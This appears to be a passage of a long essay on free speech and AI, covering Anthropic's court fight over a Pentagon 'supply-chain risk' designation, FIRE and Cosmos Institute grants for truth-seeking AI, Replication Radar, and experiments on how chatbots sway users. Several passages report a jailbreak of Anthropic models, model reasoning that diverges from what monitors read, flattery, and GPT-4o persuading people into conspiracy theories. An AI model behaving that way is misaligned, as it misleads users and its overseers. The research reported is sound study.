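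Hegseth had issued a parallel designation under a second statute, which Anthropic challenged in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The three judges refused to suspend it in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. They upheld it 2-1 on September 25. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the Pentagon had harmed the company. But they required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the harm and found "no causal connection", according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). They noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company until the contract talks failed. Judge Karen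 LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

The majority's strongest fact is that Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24 if Anthropic would not sign, two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the quarrel had been in the newspapers since January, and Michael's memorandum lists the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the decision. Lin's reading better fits the measures announced on February 27. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why it would forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. That ban was part of Lin's case, while the appeals court was considering Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

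Both courts treated Anthropic's advocacy as the protected speech. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude's design or output is speech, so FIRE's broader argument remains untested.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words describe differently the threats the law was meant to address. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.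 Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

### Is a model's output speech?

The strongest support for FIRE's broader argument may be *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which its brief does not cite. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because custom sites with original words and images were "pure speech". It rejected the argument that the sites were merely a commercial product. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, finds grounds to criticise the decision but accepts it as governing law and applies it to Claude. If a website made to a customer's order can express its designer's views, a model trained on a written statement of values can arguably express its developer's views.

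The strongest reply is that Anthropic, unlike the web designer, does not know what its product will say, and would disown some of what Claude writes. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The case, then at an early stage, was a mother's suit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Conway said the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, but she let it raise its users' right to receive information.

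Readers' rights don't depend on who is speaking, but they give Anthropic little help against the Pentagon, because the reader in this dispute was the government, which wanted fewer restrictions.

A sensible line would depend on how the output is used. When Claude explains a war to a citizen, a government that dictates the explanation interferes with what that person can learn, regardless of who counts as the speaker. But if Claude sends a command to a drone, the command is part of how a weapon operates, and government can regulate it as it regulates other weapons. Much surveillance falls between these cases. A summary of someone's private messages is text for an analyst to read, but the objection to it is about privacy and would be the same if a human had written it.

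### Is Lukianoff consistent?

In 2024 Lukianoff warned that "safety" could become a pretext for controlling ideas, yet in 2026 he and FIRE defended Anthropic's safety limits. Presumably they care about who sets the limits. Officials would have imposed the ones he feared in 2024, whereas Anthropic chose its own. On this view, the developer may add or remove a model's limits, but the government may not.

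Hegseth also wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious point about decisions in war, and many people who distrust the Pentagon would still not want a software supplier to have a veto. It justifies choosing another supplier, but not using the government's power over contractors to damage a company that said no. FIRE goes further in its brief, calling even the decision to stop doing business with Anthropic "highly suspect" because of the government's motive.

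President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" is a harder case. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. A government can reasonably ask for accurate software for its own offices, and the order says government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But a developer that sells one model to everybody may retrain it to keep its federal customers, and then officials' idea of neutrality affects what the public reads. FIRE's brief cites the rule that government may not withhold a benefit on grounds that infringe free speech, even if nobody is entitled to the benefit. That rule would apply here, and a requirement for accuracy could probably survive it more easily than a ban on one named set of political ideas.

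The answer is clearer for jawboning, informal government pressure on a private company to change or suppress speech. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might break the state's consumer-protection law. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and an official who can investigate a company should not demand a more favorable one. The brief cites *NRA v. Vullo*, in which a unanimous Supreme Court held in 2024 that regulators may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. The same principle should protect opinions about politicians in a chatbot's answers, whichever party the official belongs to.

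Who decides can't be the whole test, though. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. According to Masnick, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had described models of this class as good at finding security flaws in software. Crilly (2026) reports in *Security expert* that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. So within four months the same administration had punished Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude and then restricted its newest models until it added more. A rule based only on who decides would treat both episodes alike, but the demand for more safeguards is easier to defend if it concerned hacking, because safeguards against hacking leave people free to ask about politics.

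FIRE has opposed officials of both parties, which is good evidence that it applies its principle honestly. It supported Elon Musk's company X against a deepfake law signed by California's Democratic governor, and it supported Anthropic against a Republican administration. The Anthropic case alone would be weaker evidence, because it is easier to defend a company's right to set limits when one agrees with them, and the brief calls the company's concerns "well-founded" and spends several pages on the dangers of government surveillance.

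A rule that leaves model behaviour to developers leaves it to much the same "expert class" whose biases Lukianoff complained about in 2024. Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's constitution without a public vote. The Pentagon, at least, already had the competition between models that Lukianoff recommends. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from".

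## What would AI built for open inquiry look like?

The First Amendment leaves a developer free to make its chatbot avoid a subject, and users may never notice, because an incomplete answer reads as smoothly as a complete one. Time's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated* warned in 2024 that safeguards meant to prevent harm could turn widely used models into "instruments of hiding information, enforcing conformity".

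In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that protection against "the tyranny of the magistrate is not enough", since neighbours and employers can silence a person too. Lukianoff draws on Mill to propose countering private filtering with AI that encourages people to question what they read, including what the AI itself writes.

### Two futures and a doubtful statistic

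Lukianoff addressed this question in May 2025 with Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute, and Philipp Koralus, director of a laboratory for human-centred AI at Oxford. *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?*, published in Reason, describes two possible futures. In one, AI is a "shadow censor": hidden ranking rules bury dissent, fear of liability chills speech, flattery dulls users' judgment, and people stop asking questions. In the other, AI raises counterarguments, points out open questions and prompts people to check the sources.

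Their example of the first future is a child whose asthma might improve with an off-label drug, meaning one that regulators have approved only for another use. Thousands of people have taken it successfully, but an AI search shows only approved treatments. But those thousands of cases are weak evidence for the drug, because many of the patients might have improved anyway, whereas an approved treatment has usually passed a trial that could have shown it to be useless. By Lukianoff's own standard, the claim that the approved treatment works is better tested. A truth-seeking AI would tell the parents about both the approved treatment and the off-label drug, and how well researchers had tested each, which is harder than hiding the off-label drug or recommending it.

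The authors also write that AI already guides about a fifth of people's waking hours, citing "our 2024 time-use analysis". The figure probably comes from Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops*, where McCord estimates that recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, "mediate ~20% of our waking lives". He gives no method. His *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?* attributes the same 20% to a much wider category of smartphones, automated systems and digital interfaces. A fifth of a sixteen-hour day is a little over three hours, a believable estimate of the time many people spend on feeds and streaming services. But picking a film from a recommended list is very different from letting AI guide one's thinking.

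### Mill's Trident

The authors take three principles from Mill, which they call "Mill's Trident". The first is that everyone makes mistakes, including the authorities who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The second is that ideas improve only when they meet strong opposition. The third is that even true beliefs lose their force unless people question them regularly.

A chatbot built on these principles would admit doubt and offer the best case against its own answer. But if it supplied a counterargument to everything, it would present settled facts as open questions. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought "all the argument is on one side". A chatbot's developer has to decide which other subjects resemble mathematics in this respect.

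Supporters of online-safety rules have a broader objection, which Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* describes and rejects. They argue that Mill is out of date in a world of five billion internet users and AI-powered misinformation, because people may no longer be able to reason carefully about what they read. This is a claim about how people behave, and some researchers have tested it.

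The authors first call for transparency. They welcome Meta's release of Llama 3's weights, but add that much about the model stayed hidden and that almost nobody could afford the computing power to reproduce it. So they also want open competition, with users free to compare models side by side and to move their attention and data between them. They don't say what would make a company hand over the data. European law has given people the right to move their personal data to another service since 2018, and a similar American rule would bind companies without dictating any model's output.

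Comparing models exposes only the errors they don't share. The Oversight Board found models from several companies reluctant to criticise repressive governments, so a user who switched among them would meet the same reluctance each time. Mattox and Krosse suggest in the Ripon Forum that regular rankings would push developers to improve, citing the university presidents who often ask FIRE how to rise in its campus rankings. This could work if the rankings, unlike the one by The Future of Free Speech, also measured accuracy.

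### A million dollars in small grants

On the day the essay appeared, FIRE (2025) announced a $1 million programme with the Cosmos Institute to fund open-source AI projects. That sum includes computing credits from Prime Intellect, a platform for decentralised AI development. A typical award is $1,000 to $10,000, and the winner has 90 days to build a working prototype. Lukianoff said that the principles of free speech "must also be translated into code".

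The programme had its first 27 winners by August 2025, according to Cosmos Institute's *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025). A second round added 24 builders, some of them on a general track that Cosmos runs without FIRE. Applications for the latest round closed in July 2026, and by September the institute had chosen its largest group yet. Its *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* lists 33 projects on the track Cosmos shares with FIRE.

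Several projects closely follow ideas from the launch. FIRE suggested an arena where models debate before a crowd, and Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists BotBicker, a tournament for language models with human judges. FIRE also suggested a tamper-proof logbook of AI answers. The 2026 group includes the Anti Lethe Machine, a ledger that tracks how answers change over time, and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt's similar ledger for lawful but contested speech. Calvet-Bademunt also co-wrote the ranking of countries and models.

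A University of Oxford tool called Consider lets people practise moral arguments they are afraid to have in public. The user picks a topic and states an opinion, and the model asks questions until the two agree on a summary. The user then chooses how disagreeable the model should be and argues with it for ten minutes. Afterwards, the model gives feedback on the user's moral beliefs. The team discussed the tool with 16 experts. Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* reports that even the experts instinctively tried to beat the model in argument instead of reflecting, and that they were unsure whether encountering disagreement makes people revise their beliefs.

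Another Oxford project studies the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Safety monitors read this text for signs of trouble, but it may not reflect what produced the answer. Giovanni Occhipinti trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect such mismatches, and they were right more than 90% of the time. Adjusting the same activity restored readable reasoning in up to 46% of cases. Another language model labelled the training examples, so the classifiers may have learned its mistakes.

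One project, Thought Refractor, turns a text into flowcharts, timelines and other diagrams, and its maker has founded a company, Wondering, that uses the method in a learning app. People can sign up for Priori, which shows them the choices behind an AI answer, such as its tone and assumed values, and lets them change these. Its builder is now studying how it affects users' autonomy. The outcomes listed in Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* are mostly companies, research papers and further work, and none is a measured improvement in how users reason.

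Awards of this size can't create the competition that the essay calls for. A hundred grants of $10,000 would use up the whole fund, and no grantee could train a rival to a leading model with that amount. Many of the projects will therefore depend on models whose developers have already made the choices that worry Lukianoff. The projects can still reveal some of those choices, as Priori does.

### Replication Radar

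The project closest to Lukianoff's view of knowledge is Replication Radar, by Rhea Karty, a pre-doctoral fellow at Harvard. The Cosmos Institute lists it on its general track, though Lukianoff has also credited FIRE. Karty wants to find research fields that rest on weak findings before other scientists waste years building on them. Psychologists discovered this problem late in their own field. In the early 2010s, Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time, Zimmer (2026) reports. Karty's tool is meant for other fields too, and the Cosmos Institute considers AI research a strong candidate for the next replication crisis because small changes to an experiment can alter its result.

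The tool takes in papers and stores them as a graph, a network that records how they are connected. It then runs the user's queries, scores each paper and displays the result. It looks for these warning signs:

- authors who form a tight cluster
- rings of researchers who cite one another
- sudden bursts of citations
- work concentrated in similar institutions
- retractions that have not reached the papers citing the retracted work
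- small samples

The user can add an analysis by a language model.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) explains why a tight cluster is a bad sign. Scientists usually set out to confirm a finding because they already work close to the people who made it, so their confirmation is less independent than it looks. Small samples are risky because chance can easily produce a striking result in a small group, and journals favor striking results. But each sign can also have an innocent cause. A new field has few authors, and a real discovery also attracts a burst of citations.

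Karty tested the tool on psychology, using only data from before the replication crisis, and it detected "most of the papers involved". Excluding later data was right, because a tool with access to the failed replications would have had nothing to predict. But Cosmos does not report how many papers were involved or how many sound ones the tool also flagged. Without the second figure, readers can't tell how well the tool separated bad papers from sound ones. Hindsight may also have helped, because anyone choosing warning signs today knows that small samples caused trouble in psychology. If the test used a language model, its training data probably included accounts of the crisis.

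False alarms limit how a tool that flags unreliable papers should be used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are unreliable, and a tool catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the 900 sound papers. It will flag 80 unreliable papers and 180 sound ones, so only about three in ten flagged papers will be unreliable. Nobody should judge a scientist on such a warning, but it would still help a laboratory choose which studies to repeat, because only one in ten of all the papers is unreliable.

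The result depends a lot on how many of the papers are unreliable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, in which 49.3% of the papers held up. If half of the 1,000 papers were unreliable, the same tool would flag 400 papers correctly and only 100 wrongly. A failed replication does not prove the original claim false, so the true share may be lower than half. Even so, false alarms are a smaller problem in a field with many unreliable papers than in one with few.

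Earlier attempts to predict replicability with AI had discouraging results. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems that drew on human judgments and a limited set of replication results. They matched the pattern of experts' judgments modestly well but "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". Newer models may do better. Karty wants to use Replication Radar to warn about whole fields, but has so far reported a result only for one already known to be in trouble. A fair test would also include fields whose findings later held up.

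### The knowledge crawler and the Reality Test Project

In May 2026 Lukianoff connected Karty's tool to a much larger idea, a "knowledge crawler" that would use AI to read as much of human knowledge as possible, including papers, books, old debates, retractions and experiments that found nothing. It would then check whether a famous study ever replicated, or whether a field rests on three papers that nobody has checked in twenty years. It might also find forgotten papers that were correct but ahead of their time. Lukianoff would include the humanities, because historians and critics also make checkable factual claims. The plan follows from his view of human knowledge as "a project of subtraction".

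Lukianoff thinks AI could produce a much clearer map of what people know in "a handful of years", a job that might once have taken a century. He admits that copyright and defensive institutions would make it hard. There are also more basic limits. Somebody would still have to repeat the unchecked studies, and a crawler can't read the many experiments that found nothing and were never written up. The SCORE project, which assessed 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, grew to include 865 researchers. A crawler would be most useful for choosing which studies such researchers should repeat first.

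Lukianoff's other proposal is the Reality Test Project. Gibb describes Lukianoff's plans as a "comprehensive disconfirmation apparatus", meaning an organised effort to find out which claims are false, with AI doing part of the work. Gibb again objects to government funding of universities, which he compares to an established church. He wants to "defund the establishment", and he predicts that the Reality Test Project would become "just another institution waiting to be captured".

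SCORE is a good reply to the first part of that objection. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded SCORE, which is one of the largest tests of academic research ever made. Government funding may favour some ideas over others, but it can also pay for exposing the flaws in those ideas. Gibb's fear of capture is harder to answer. The project could best guard against it by publishing its methods and error rates, and by letting its opponents run the same checks on claims that Lukianoff and FIRE rely on.

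Kling agrees that AI could show how badly universities behave, but objects that "we don't need AI for that". He is right about the general problem, which Nosek and his colleagues exposed by repeating experiments. But a doctor or graduate student who knows that about half of a group of papers failed to replicate still doesn't know which half to ignore. AI could be valuable if it can learn to identify which papers are unreliable.

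### Does AI sharpen judgment or dull it?

All of these tools need users who are willing to disagree with a machine. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested that willingness in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Many could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles wrong. In the first experiment, people with a chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

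Across the experiments, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after it made errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right helped them catch more of the mistakes, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

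These were short puzzles with little at stake, and it is reasonable to trust a chatbot on them if it has usually been right before. But people come to trust AI in ordinary life the same way, and the more reliable it becomes, the less practice they get at catching its errors.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported a more hopeful result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it and give their evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

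This is good evidence that argument can still change people's minds. Many participants had held their belief for years, and a few minutes of specific, accurate replies weakened it. But the researchers had told the model which way to argue, so participants heard only one side, and the experiment can't show whether they became better at judging the next case they heard.

A follow-up by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), shows this limit. They had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with 2,724 people who were unsure about it, and told the model to argue for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did much the same. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI more favourably. Telling the model to use only accurate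 information sharply reduced how well it spread the theories, so an instruction from the developer protected users better than their own judgment did.

Developers can also design AI to make people think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people try designs that do this, such as asking for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. With these designs, people followed bad advice less often than when the AI explained its suggestions, but they gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

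That is a problem for Lukianoff's faith in competition, because companies compete for users, and users may prefer the model that flatters them. The psychologist Steve Rathje, one of the grantees in Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, is trying to build a chatbot that doesn't flatter people but that they still enjoy using.
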